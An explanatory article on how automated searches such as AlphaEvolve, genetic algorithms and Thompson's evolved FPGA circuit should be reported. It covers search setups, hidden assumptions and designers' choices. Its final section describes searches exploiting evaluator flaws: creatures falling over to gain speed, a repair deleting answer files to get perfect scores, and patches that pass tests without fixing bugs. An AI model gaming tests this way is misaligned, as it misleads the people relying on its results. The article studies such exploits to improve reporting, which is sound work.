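# Reporting how a system was found by automated search: setup, hidden assumptions and designers' choices

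## What an automated search is and what a report on it is asked to prove

An automated search is a computer procedure that produces possible solutions to a problem, scores each one, and uses the scores to choose what to try next. Engineers have found electronic circuits this way, and mathematicians have found geometric constructions. Training a neural network, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is also a search for the numbers that determine the network's behaviour. In all these cases, people design the procedure that produces the result.

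Readers can't tell from the finished circuit, program or network how many attempts failed, what knowledge the designers put in at the start, or whether it works only because of some accident in the equipment. For that, they need a report of the *search setup*, which is everything people fix before or during a search that affects what it finds. How much of the setup a report must describe depends on what its authors want to prove.

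### The parts of a search

One standard test for search systems is to place 26 circles of any sizes inside a square with sides of length 1, so that no two overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, include it among 67 problems they gave to AlphaEvolve, a search system built at Google DeepMind.

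A person can construct a fairly good packing by hand. Five rows of five circles, each of radius 0.1, fit in the square, and their radii sum to 2.5. A twenty-sixth circle, of radius 0.1 × (√2 − 1), or about 0.0414, fits in the gap between four of them and brings the sum to 2.5414. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the system, raised the best known sum from 2.6340 to 2.6358.

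A *candidate* is one thing that the search tries. Here it is a list of 78 numbers: two coordinates and a radius for each circle. The *evaluator* is the procedure that gives a candidate its score. Writing $(x_i, y_i)$ for the centre of circle $i$ and $r_i$ for its radius, it first checks that every circle lies inside the square,

$$r_i \le x_i \le 1 - r_i, \qquad r_i \le y_i \le 1 - r_i,$$

and that no two circles overlap,

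$$\sqrt{(x_i - x_j)^2 + (y_i - y_j)^2} \ \ge\ r_i + r_j \quad \text{for every pair } i, j.$$

That makes 104 checks against the walls and 325 between pairs of circles. If all of them pass, the score is the sum of the radii. If one fails, the designers have to choose whether to reject the candidate or subtract a penalty that grows with the overlap. Georgiev and colleagues used such a penalty in a related problem about packing polygons and solids. A penalty lets the search pass through slightly invalid arrangements on its way to better valid ones.

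The *search space* is the set of candidates that the search can reach, and it depends on how the designers represent candidates. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, forbade radii above 0.1, although good packings contain circles with radii of about 0.13. Three different search methods stopped at the same lower sum. The paper prints that sum as 2.514, probably a slip for 2.541, since the pencil-and-paper packing above obeys the limit and already reaches 2.5414. Other restrictions exclude no optimal packing. In one experiment in *ExpEvolve* (2026), the search proposes only the 26 centres, and a linear program (a standard method for maximising a sum under linear constraints) computes the best radii for those centres, so the search handles 52 numbers instead of 78.

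The *budget* is the limit on what the search may use, and authors count it in different units. Gideoni and colleagues gave each method 20 dollars per problem. *ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025), which presents an open-source system from the company Sakana AI, counts 150 evaluated programs. Converting one figure into the other requires further details, because a single evaluation can include several minutes of computing.

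The search also needs a rule for making new candidates. The simplest rule, called hill climbing, moves or resizes one circle slightly and keeps the change if the score rises. This search gets stuck at the five-by-five grid. Every circle there touches its neighbours or the walls, so no small change to a single circle can raise the sum above 2.5414. Most of the more elaborate methods are designed to escape such dead ends.

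### Genetic algorithms

A genetic algorithm keeps many candidates at once and borrows its vocabulary from biology. For the packing it would run as follows.

1. Create a *population*, say 100 packings with random positions and radii.
2. Score every packing with the evaluator, which in this setting often goes by the name of fitness function.
3. Select parents, with better packings more likely to be picked.
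4. Combine two parents into a new packing (*crossover*), for instance by taking 13 circles from one and 13 from the other.
5. Change the new packing a little at random (*mutation*).
6. Score the new packings, let them replace the worst old ones, and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

Selection needs a formula. One that Lange and colleagues offer in their system ranks the candidates from best ($k = 1$) to worst and picks the candidate of rank $k_i$ with probability

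$$p_i = \frac{k_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j k_j^{-\alpha}}.$$

With four candidates and $\alpha = 1$, the probabilities are 48, 24, 16 and 12 per cent. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives every candidate the same chance. With a very large $\alpha$, only the best candidate has offspring, which is hill climbing again.

Crossover is harder to get right than it looks in the list. Thirteen circles from one packing will usually overlap with thirteen from another. If the designers first sort the circles from left to right, the child inherits roughly the left half of one parent and the right half of the other, and overlaps occur mainly where the halves meet. Sorting the circles adds a small piece of human knowledge about the problem that nobody could detect in the final 78 numbers.

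### Code evolution

In code evolution, the candidates are computer programs, and a language model writes the new variants. Random changes to program text nearly always break the program. A language model can make changes that have some reason behind them and don't break the program, but each one takes far more computation than slightly moving a circle, so the search tries far fewer variants.

Novikov and colleagues give AlphaEvolve's main loop in six lines of pseudo-code. The system draws a parent program and some other earlier programs from a database, builds a prompt from them, and asks the language model for an edit. It then applies the edit, runs the evaluator on the new program, and stores the program with its score. AlphaEvolve's user supplies the evaluator, a first program and, optionally, background knowledge. The draw from the database serves as the selection step of an evolutionary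 algorithm, and the edit serves as mutation. ShinkaEvolve sometimes adds crossover by putting two programs into the prompt and instructing the model to combine them.

For the packing, a program can either produce the circles directly or search for them. Georgiev and colleagues mostly used programs that search. Each program had a fixed time, for example 100 seconds, to improve on the best construction so far, and was scored on the best construction it found. *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (2026) reprints a prompt for OpenEvolve, another open-source system, that calls for an explicit construction "rather than an iterative search algorithm". The two systems therefore have different search spaces, although both pack 26 circles.

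The language model also adds knowledge that random mutations do not contain. Gideoni and colleagues point out that the models in their tests could not have memorised AlphaEvolve's packing, because the models' knowledge cutoff was January 2025, some months before the packing appeared. But any such model's training data includes many examples of general numerical optimisation techniques, so the model's name and version are part of the search setup.

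### Gradient descent

The best packing program that Lange and colleagues report begins with circles on a spiral and then improves them with, among other things, a method that follows gradients. A gradient gives, for every number in a candidate at once, the direction and rate at which a small change would alter the score. To use one on the packing, a designer can write the goal as a single quantity to be made small (a *loss*), such as

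$$L = -\sum_i r_i + \lambda \sum_{i<j} \max(0,\ r_i + r_j - d_{ij})^2,$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two centres and $\lambda$ sets the price of overlap. A similar term handles the walls. Gradient descent then repeats one step, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$, in which $w$ stands for all 78 numbers and $\eta$ for the step size.

Training a neural network applies the same step to its *weights*, the adjustable numbers inside it (billions in a large network). A candidate is one setting of the weights, and the search space is every setting that the chosen architecture allows. The loss measures the network's errors on training data. Training usually works on one candidate at a time instead of a population, and the random starting weights and the order of the data influence the final weights. A network therefore has a search setup, as an evolved program does, and the data is part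 of the evaluator.

### Choices, artefacts and assumptions

When a result depends on something readers did not expect, critics tend to describe the problem loosely. Three words are worth distinguishing, because readers need to look in a different place for each.

A *designer's choice* is a decision made by a person that affects the result. The OpenEvolve prompt contains several, such as the value to beat, 2.635, and a note that dense regions of a packing often follow hexagonal patterns. The first program is also a designer's choice. The one that *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reprints for this task already arranges circles in two concentric rings. Choices also accumulate between runs. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions.

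An *exploited artefact* is an accidental feature of the hardware, the evaluator or the data that a result depends on but that is not part of the intended task. It may be in the physical world or in the code. For example, a circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved in the 1990s depended on physical peculiarities of its chip.

A *hidden assumption* is a condition that the result needs and that the report does not state, whether or not its authors knew of it. Adding one sentence to the report can remove it. For example, *Escher-Loop* (2026) gives its best packing both as a sum, 2.63522, and as a normalised score, 1.0001. The sum is slightly below AlphaEvolve's 2.63586, and dividing by that value would give 0.9998. The printed score, which suggests an improvement on AlphaEvolve, is consistent with dividing by the rounded value 2.635 instead. If the paper had printed only the normalised score, without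 the divisor, the rounding would have been a hidden assumption.

One fact can answer to all three descriptions. Suppose that a programmer lets the packing evaluator pass overlaps of up to 0.00001, so that rounding errors do not disqualify good packings. A search can then enlarge every radius by half that amount and gain 26 × 0.000005 = 0.00013. This is more than the whole distance between AlphaEvolve's 2.63586 and the 2.63598 that Gideoni and colleagues obtained with ShinkaEvolve. The tolerance is a choice, since somebody typed it. The extra 0.00013 exploits an artefact, since the task allows no overlap. And if the report says nothing about it, "these circles do not overlap" rests on a hidden assumption. (The checking code from AlphaEvolve, which Gideoni and colleagues reprint, has no such tolerance.)

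Georgiev and colleagues describe a real case of this kind, in a problem about how few triangles a graph with a given density of edges can have. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, each of which gave one point on a chart. The score was the area under straight lines joining the points, with smaller areas better. The true boundary bulges upwards between certain points, so a straight line can pass below it, where no graph can exist. The search placed its points to cut off as much of the bulge as possible and obtained an area smaller than the proven minimum. This result was an artefact of the team's choice of straight lines, which assumed that everything on a line between two possible points is also possible. The team noticed because a theorem had already established the right answer. On an open problem, the same score might have been published as a discovery, with the assumption unstated. After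 the team replaced the straight lines with bounds that hold for every graph, the search converged on the known curve.

### Three kinds of claim

A *product claim* is the claim that the found system works. For the packing, the claim is that these 26 circles fit into the square and their radii sum to 2.6358. Anyone who has the coordinates can check this in a few lines of code, with the 429 comparisons above and one addition, without trusting the authors, their evaluator or their account of the search. If the original evaluator had a tolerance, an independent check without one would expose it. Novikov and colleagues published the data and verification code for their constructions, which is all that this claim requires. The coordinates prove that a sum this large is possible, but not that it is the maximum. Later authors refined the published packing in its further decimal places, and a new AlphaEvolve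 run then overtook them.

A *scope claim* says that the system also works under other conditions. Coordinates for 26 circles don't solve the problem for 27, though the program that produced them might. To judge that, a reader needs results for other numbers of circles and has to know which numbers the search had already used for scoring. Georgiev and colleagues sometimes scored programs on many problem sizes at once to find general constructions, and they warn against overinterpreting the results. In a problem about sums and products of numbers, AlphaEvolve's sets beat the expected growth rate at the sizes tested, but Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the advantage was due to the small sizes and would become negligible in the limit.

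A *method claim* credits the search method for the result. Lange and colleagues make one when they write that ShinkaEvolve found a record packing with only 150 samples, where earlier systems needed thousands. This claim can't be checked from the 78 numbers alone, because the same list could come from a clever search, a crude search with a lot of compute, or a copy. Copying is now a practical possibility. *EvoDuet* (2026) describes a system that openly combines web search with problem solving, and its printed queries include one for a file with the coordinates of the packing with sum 2.635977. A packing obtained from that file would pass every geometric check but would be no evidence that the method is good at packing circles.

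To judge a claim about a method, a reader needs to know what another method would have achieved from the same starting point. Gideoni and colleagues gave three methods the same minimal prompt and 20-dollar budget. ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598. Repeatedly asking a language model for new programs, with a few randomly chosen earlier ones in the prompt, reached 2.63590, and asking it afresh each time reached 2.632. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so the order of the first two means little, but the closeness of the results is evidence against crediting the record to ShinkaEvolve's more elaborate machinery. They also found that hints in the prompt changed how often ShinkaEvolve found its best packing. Comparisons can be uneven even within a single paper. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compares its own open-source system with OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve under matched budgets, but with AlphaEvolve,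 whose code is not public, only through its developers' reported results.

Novikov and colleagues make product claims and method claims in the same paper. Gideoni and colleagues consider both contributions valuable but deny that a discovery shows its method is efficient. They think even authors who only want to present a discovery should publish the knowledge and setup that went into it, because otherwise other people may be unable to reproduce the discovery or build on it. This is more disclosure than the product claim strictly needs.

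## Physical conditions an evolved circuit came to depend on

An electronic circuit with the same settings can behave differently depending on the piece of silicon that holds it, the temperature, and sometimes the equipment next to it, whereas the coordinates of 26 circles give the same sum on every computer. The best-known example is the circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved at the University of Sussex in the mid-1990s. Some details have changed in the many retellings of its story, but Thompson (1996), *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, gives enough information to check them and to see which conditions the result needed.

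### How Thompson ran the search

Thompson used a Xilinx XC6216, a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), which is a chip made up of many small cells. The user writes bits into the chip's memory to choose what each cell computes and which neighbours it takes inputs from. The XC6216 has 64 × 64 cells, and Thompson gave the search a 10 × 10 corner of it. Each cell has 18 bits, so a candidate was a string of 1,800 bits. No setting of these bits can damage the chip, so he could let the search try any string.

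The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, ideally by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock (a regular signal that keeps a digital circuit in step) or with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson allowed neither. A signal crosses one cell in a few nanoseconds, while the waves have periods of 1 and 0.1 milliseconds, which are tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of times longer. Thompson reports that many people thought the task impossible.

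Thompson scored every candidate on the real chip, a method called *intrinsic evolution*. The alternative is to score candidates in a simulator, where a physical effect can influence the result only if somebody has modelled it. (A search can also exploit bugs in the simulator.) On a real chip, anything that changes the output can change the score. Thompson thought that earlier work had treated hardware merely as a fast way to run an idealised model, and he wanted the search to use the silicon's natural behaviour.

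The search was a genetic algorithm that began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. In each generation it kept the best candidate unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with crossover in 70 per cent of cases and an average of 2.7 changed bits per candidate. To score a candidate, the equipment reset the chip, loaded the bits and played ten half-second bursts of sound, five of each tone, in a new random order each time. At five seconds per candidate, 5,000 generations of 50 take about two weeks. Thompson reports that the whole experiment took two to three weeks.

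### The scoring rule

During each burst, an analogue integrator added up the output voltage. Writing $i_t$ for its reading at the end of burst $t$, $S_1$ for the five bursts at 1 kHz and $S_{10}$ for the five at 10 kHz, the score was

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1 \sum_{t \in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2 \sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|, \qquad k_1 = \frac{1}{30730.746}, \quad k_2 = \frac{1}{30527.973}.$$

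Apart from the two constants, this is the difference between the average outputs for the two tones. The constants are there so that a circuit that merely passes its input through to its output scores zero. Such a circuit's output is high half the time whichever tone is playing, but the integrator gave slightly different readings for the two frequencies. Judging from the constants, the readings were about 30,731 and 30,528, a difference of 0.7 per cent. With both constants set to 1, pass-through circuits received a small score because of this difference, and Thompson found that the search got stuck on them. He measured the effect and chose the constants to cancel it.

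An earlier scoring rule recorded only whether the output was above or below the voltage at which a digital chip reads a 1, and it failed altogether. Thompson attributes the failure to the search needing a series of very small improvements, each of which raises the score. In the successful run, the best circuit after 220 generations still copied its input, but with a rapid oscillation that slightly lowered the high voltage. Under the earlier rule, this circuit would have scored the same as a plain wire.

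By generation 1,400 the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with waveforms that Thompson says would look absurd to a digital designer. By generation 2,800 the two outputs had swapped, which did not affect the score because it ignores the sign of the difference. The last stray spikes disappeared at about generation 4,100. Thompson kept the search running but saw no further change, and he took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one, a choice he calls arbitrary.

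### Which cells mattered

Thompson then tried to find which of the 100 cells the circuit was using. He first traced every path of wires and cells that ended at the output and removed everything else, which left about half of the cells and wires. To be cautious, he counted a cell's input even if the cell's logic function should in theory ignore it, because nobody knew how these cells behave in feedback loops without a clock.

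The second step was an experiment in which a program picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and scored the circuit again. If the score fell, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the clamp in place. It repeated this until it could clamp no more cells without lowering the score. Each scoring took longer than during the search, so that small losses would show, but it still missed some. Several cells in the top left corner had so little influence that the program clamped them one by one without registering a loss, although the clamps together had a noticeable effect. Thompson checked these cells by watching an oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for occasional spikes. The number of cells that "matter" therefore depends somewhat on how sensitive the test is.

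Thompson counts 32 cells in the working circuit. In his diagram, some of them have no wired path to the output, yet clamping them to a constant value made the circuit worse. Clamping one in the top left corner caused only a few unwanted pulses or a short delay when the tone changed, while clamping one at the bottom right degraded the circuit severely. Two active connections pass through the bottom-right cell to other cells, but no other cell receives what that cell itself computes.

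Thompson suggested that such cells could influence their neighbours through the shared power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling, but he established neither. Some years later, he and his colleague Paul Layzell found that these cells all lay on or beside signal paths whose exact delays were critical, and that changing those delays in a simulation had a similar effect. How the circuit measured the length of a wave was harder to explain. Neither a simulation of the whole circuit nor a version built from separate small chips ever reproduced its behaviour. In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell could still only suggest "possibly parasitic capacitance", the small, unintended capacity of wires and components to store charge.

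### Heat, cold and another part of the chip

The search scored every candidate with the chip's case at 31.2 °C, give or take 5 °C. At 31.2 °C, the final circuit gave a steady 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz, so the 1 kHz and 10 kHz test tones were both well within the ranges where the output was steady. Thompson heated the chip by putting a 60-watt light bulb near it and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a cool, breezy evening. Heating and cooling both shifted the frequencies at which the output changed. At 43.0 °C, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time, and at 23.5 °C, the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped to 5 volts for a small fraction of the time.

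Thompson states that the circuit worked perfectly over the 10 °C range it experienced during the search, and that nobody could reasonably expect more. According to his figures, its lower operating limit is between 23.5 and 26.2 °C and its upper limit is between 36.2 and 43.0 °C. Layzell (1998), in *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*, compares the circuit's range of ±5 °C with about ±60 °C for most commercial integrated circuits.

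Thompson also loaded the whole final population into a different 10 × 10 region of the same chip. The best candidate lost about 7 per cent of its score there. Another came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score, and after 100 more generations the search had recovered perfect performance. When he moved this new population back to the original region, the candidate that had been best in the new region lost some of its score, but another worked perfectly. The population therefore contained circuits suited to more than one region of the chip, which a report that published only the best circuit would not have shown.

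### The retellings

The journalist Clive Davidson (2007), in a magazine article first published in 1997, describes a later circuit that distinguished the spoken words "go" and "stop". He writes that Thompson could not ask the circuit's designer how it worked "because there wasn't one". Although nobody designed the wiring, somebody chose the task, the corner of the chip, the mutation rate and, after another scoring rule had failed, a scoring rule with constants given to eight digits.

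Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007), a popular account of the tone experiment, gives 37 cells instead of 32. According to the article, five of them had no connection to the rest, yet disabling any one of the five stopped the circuit from distinguishing the tones. Somebody may have added the five unconnected cells to Thompson's total of 32. The claim about disabling them is wrong for the cells in the top left corner, where Thompson found only a small effect. The article also names magnetic fields as the most likely mechanism, which is more definite than anything in Thompson's paper.

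The article also says that the circuit did not work reliably on other chips of the same type. In the 1996 paper, Thompson asks whether the circuit would surely fail on another chip, but tests it only on another region of the same chip. By January 1998 Layzell, who worked in the same department, was making the stronger claim that the circuit "failed to work" on another chip or another area of the same chip. When Thompson did try a second chip of the same type, the circuit performed worse there. The popular account is therefore roughly right on this point, but the experiment it describes does not provide the evidence for it.

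The same fault can be reported as a 7 per cent loss or as a failure to work. The score is almost exactly proportional to the difference between two average voltages. If a perfect circuit has a difference of 5 volts, a loss of 7 per cent leaves 4.65 volts, which could mean that the output is wrong for 7 per cent of the time while one of the tones is playing. Such a circuit is a good candidate in a search, with only a little left to improve, but it is broken for an engineer who needs a steady signal. A report should therefore give the size of the loss as well as saying whether the circuit still works.

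### Circuits that used the laboratory

Layzell built his own equipment for intrinsic evolution, a board with a matrix of about 1,500 electronic switches that could connect transistors in almost any arrangement. In the experiment that Bird and Layzell describe, the search had to connect ten transistors so that they would oscillate at 25 kHz, without any capacitors. The score was

$$\text{fitness} = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr) & \text{if } f > 60\ \text{Hz},\\[4pt] a & \text{if } f \le 60\ \text{Hz}, \end{cases}$$

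where $a$ and $f$ are the amplitude and frequency of the output, averaged over 20 samples taken in 2 milliseconds, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of the 20 frequencies, and $k$ is a constant. The fraction rewards a constant frequency. The separate term $a$ rewards a strong output of any kind, even noise. Layzell added it because networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate by chance, and when he rewarded only genuine oscillation the search did not get started.

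Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 per cent of the target. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. On the oscilloscope, their signals were weak (10 to 50 millivolts) and changed frequency rapidly. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, and that the waves were stable enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The copper tracks on the board served as an aerial. The evidence is indirect but reasonable. An open switch gave the circuits the very high input resistance that a radio needs, and many of the circuits that did not oscillate had a higher output when somebody held a hand nearby. Bird and Layzell do not report switching the computers off, which would have tested the explanation directly.

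The designers expected interference from the 50 Hz hum of the British mains, so they set the limit of 60 Hz to keep the hum from being counted as oscillation. The search used a different stray signal, which they had not expected.

Even the successful oscillators depended on their particular components and surroundings. When Layzell swapped the transistors for others of the same type, the frequency changed by as much as 30 per cent. Some oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading the circuit made it work again, whether or not the iron was plugged in, but only if the switches closed in the original order. Presumably that order left a particular charge somewhere on the board. In earlier experiments, circuits had worked only while the oscilloscope was attached, because they used it as a path to 0 volts.

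### Searching on several chips at once

A search can exploit any condition that stays constant while it scores candidates, so one remedy is to vary more of those conditions. Thompson planned to score every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, each at a different temperature, and to vary the supply voltage as well. A candidate would have to work on all the chips to score well, and because the chips would run in parallel, the search would take no longer. He thought a search might even find a general solution more easily than a specialised one, but he did not promise success, because no set of chips covers every combination of conditions.

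Layzell considered two alternatives and rejected both. The first was to build only from temperature-insensitive parts. But the cells of the Xilinx chip already had a commercial temperature range, and the search had still found a temperature-sensitive property in them. The second was to heat and cool a single chip while scoring each candidate. No chip can change temperature fast enough for that, and the packaging would not survive the repeated changes. He considered Thompson's plan the only practical one, but he also worried that it would rule out many of the physical effects that made intrinsic evolution interesting.

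The apparatus became known as the "Evolvatron", and the research continued in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (Thompson, 1998) and *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000). Xilinx then discontinued the chip, and later manufacturers kept the meaning of their configuration bits secret, so work on other FPGAs largely stopped.

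Such experiments resumed after engineers had decoded the configuration bits of a newer and cheaper chip, the Lattice iCE40. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) first made a comparison that the earlier experiments lacked. They designed a simple oscillator by hand, again without a clock, and loaded it onto four chips of the same model. The fastest ran almost 6 per cent faster than the slowest. Differences between chips therefore affect hand-designed circuits too, but they mattered much more for an evolved oscillator. When Whitley and colleagues moved it from its own chip to three others, it gave no output on two and ran at a completely different frequency, about 30 kHz, on the third. Heating it to 62 °C on its own chip raised its frequency by several orders of magnitude, until the output fell to 0 volts. After refrigeration at 7 °C,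 it gave no normal output until it had warmed up for several minutes. This is only one evolved circuit, and it was never very stable, since its frequency wandered by up to 100 Hz even at room temperature. But it shows that an evolved circuit can still depend on its particular chip and temperature on hardware newer than that of the 1990s.

### Legitimate solution or artefact?

It is not obvious that Thompson's circuit exploited an artefact, because an exploited artefact has to lie outside the intended task, and Thompson intended the search to use the physics of the chip. He argued that human designers can't calculate how every piece of metal and silicon in a circuit affects every other, so they have to divide the circuit into parts and restrict how the parts interact. A search that measures real hardware can do without those restrictions. Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999) argue more generally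 in *Explorations in design space* that conventional methods never consider most of the possible circuits, and that some of those they miss may be better. The evidence from the tone experiment is limited. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would have needed significantly more silicon, but he had no rival design to compare it with and conceded that a "genius designer" might prove him wrong.

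Thompson called the circuit's dependence on one patch of silicon the outstanding problem of the approach. A year earlier, at a workshop in Lausanne, he and two colleagues had said that freedom from human design rules "comes at some cost" (*Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1996).

Ordinary engineering has a similar trade-off. Layzell gives the example of the BC109, a common transistor whose current gain is typically 350 but varies between 200 and 800 from one specimen to the next. An engineer who has measured the gain of one specimen can build an amplifier around it with only two resistors, but the amplifier will fail with another BC109. In practice, engineers use about four times as many external components to get an amplifier that needs only a certain minimum gain. Both designs use the physics of the transistor, but the second relies only on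 a property that every BC109 has.

This suggests that a physical condition can count as part of the solution if the report names it and the user can supply it. The circuits that needed an oscilloscope easily pass this test. The instrument's input has a resistance of 10 million ohms, and when Layzell simulated the circuit with an ordinary resistance in its place, it worked. Once identified, the condition could be treated as another component. The oscillator that stopped when the soldering iron was unplugged fails the test, because nobody can specify the disturbance in the power supply that disrupted it. Thompson's circuit passes only partly, because a user can keep a chip at 31 °C but can't order another chip with the same microscopic delays.

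The user can avoid that last difficulty by keeping the original chip, in which case the product is the chip together with its 1,800 bits. Alternatively, the user can repeat the last part of the search on each new chip, in which case the product includes the scoring equipment. At five seconds per candidate, Thompson's 100 extra generations would take about seven hours. Keymeulen, Zebulum and colleagues at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory pursued a related idea for space missions in *High Temperature Experiments for Circuit Self-Recovery* (2004), in which a circuit affected by heat recovers through reconfiguration in place.

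The radio is a harder case. As an oscillator it is an artefact, because it only relays what nearby computers emit. Bird and Layzell, however, present it as a new sensor. They argue that the programmer of a simulation must decide in advance which features of the surroundings can affect the device, so a simulated search can use only those features. Their transistors had no fixed roles and responded to many physical influences, and the search produced a radio receiver that nobody had specified. This is a convincing argument about simulation, but the aim changed after the result was in. The search had rewarded strong output near 25 kHz, not reception, so the radio is little evidence of how good intrinsic evolution is at building sensors. A report may present such a find as a success if it states the original task and score, as Bird and Layzell do.

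### What the report has to state

When a circuit is scored on real hardware, its bits or wiring diagram don't fully describe what the search found. The table below lists the physical conditions that also mattered in these experiments and how fully Thompson's paper covers each one.

| Condition | In Thompson's paper | A case where it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| Device | A pre-release XC6216, with the region used | Replacement transistors changed an oscillator's frequency by up to 30 per cent (Bird and Layzell) |
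| State at the start | Reset before every test | An oscillator needed its switches set in one particular order (Bird and Layzell) |
| Temperature | Range during the search, and errors at 23.5 and 43.0 °C | An evolved oscillator stopped when heated (Whitley and colleagues) |
| Power supply | No tolerance given; variation planned for later | Unplugging a soldering iron stopped an oscillator (Bird and Layzell) |
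| Attached instruments | An oscilloscope on the output throughout; no test without it | Circuits used the oscilloscope as a path to 0 volts (Bird and Layzell) |
| Length of the test | Five seconds per candidate | Radio signals looked steady for 2 milliseconds (Bird and Layzell) |

Thompson's report is unusually thorough, and most of what we know about his circuit's weaknesses comes from it. The gaps in the table are easier to see now than in 1996. He had no particular reason to suspect the oscilloscope until Layzell's circuits failed without one.

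A paper that makes a product claim about one circuit on one bench has to describe the device and the bench. A paper that makes a scope claim also has to report how many other devices were tried, under which conditions, and what happened on each, including those that gave no output. It should list the conditions present during the search separately from those tested afterwards. Thompson's circuit evolved in one region of one chip at 26 to 36 °C. It was later tested, unchanged, at two other temperatures and in one other region, and it made errors in all three tests.

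## Flaws in the scoring that a search turns to its advantage

Evolved circuits can depend on a chip's temperature, or on a soldering iron, because those conditions happened to be present during scoring. When the candidates are programs or lists of numbers, the weak point is often the evaluator. An *evaluator flaw* is a gap between what the evaluator scores and what its designers want. Nearly every evaluator has such flaws, because it must replace a goal such as "fix this bug" with something a computer can measure, such as "pass these tests".

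A scoring flaw can stay harmless for a long time. Suppose an evaluator accepts some candidates that its designers would reject. If all of these score lower than the best legitimate candidate, a thorough search will pass over them. If even one scores higher, a longer or better search is more likely to end on it, and so can raise the score while making the product worse. A result that depends on such a flaw is an exploited artefact, and the designers usually learn of the flaw only from the result.

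### Stories that stayed out of the papers

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018; journal version 2020) collects first-hand accounts of evolutionary searches that surprised the people running them. One comes from Karl Sims, who in the early 1990s evolved simulated creatures built from blocks. He scored them by their average speed over the ground, hoping they would learn to walk. The search instead produced tall, stiff bodies that gained speed by falling over. Sims removed this advantage by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

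Two more cases come from GenProg, a system that uses evolution to repair faulty programs. In the first, the tests for a sorting program checked whether its output was in order. The winning repair made the program return an empty list, which counts as sorted. In the second, the score depended on how closely the output matched correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the comparison then gave it and other candidates perfect scores.

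According to Lehman and colleagues, most such exploits are never published, because researchers treat them as obstacles, fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish the second result. The stories spread by word of mouth at conferences. A paper therefore normally describes the last version of an evaluator and leaves out the exploits that shaped it. We can't estimate how common exploits are from their collection, since its organisers asked on mailing lists for good stories and printed 32 anecdotes chosen from 90 submissions. It does show that experienced researchers in many laboratories ran into them.

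### Patches that passed the tests

The published results for GenProg also included exploits. The system takes a buggy program and a suite of tests, at least one of which the program fails. It edits the program, scores each version by the number of tests it passes, and accepts a patch when the patched program passes them all. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real software.

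In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) examined the patches behind that number and the patches from two related systems, RSRepair and AE. They first checked whether the patched programs gave correct outputs for the inputs in the existing tests, and then whether the patches removed the bugs.

| System | Reported as fixed | Correct outputs on the existing tests | Bug actually fixed |
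|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

The first drop, from 55 to 18 for GenProg, comes from the scripts that ran the tests. Some of them checked only whether the program had ended with exit code 0, the signal for a normal finish, without checking its output. The second, from 18 to 2, comes from the tests themselves, which covered too little of what the programs were supposed to do. If a program crashes inside a feature that hardly any test uses, deleting the feature stops the crash and every test passes. Of the 110 GenProg patches that passed the existing tests properly, 104 amounted to a single deletion of this kind. Some of the patches that Qi and colleagues examined also opened new security holes.

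They then repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed each bad patch, and reran GenProg's search on the bugs for which it had produced incorrect patches. It found no patches at all, possibly because its search space contained few correct ones. The search space of a later system, SPR, contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg's contained correct patches for only three of those 20. The scoring may also have contributed. Most of the faulty programs failed only one test, so a patch gained either one point or nothing, and the score could not guide the search by rewarding partial progress.

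The flaw also affected the claim about GenProg's method. Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali that can do little except delete code. On the same bugs, it produced 27 patches that passed the existing tests, 3 of them correct, which was at least as many of each as any of the three more elaborate systems produced. GenProg's evolutionary search had therefore added no measurable benefit on these bugs, and nobody could see this while GenProg was credited with fixing 55 of them.

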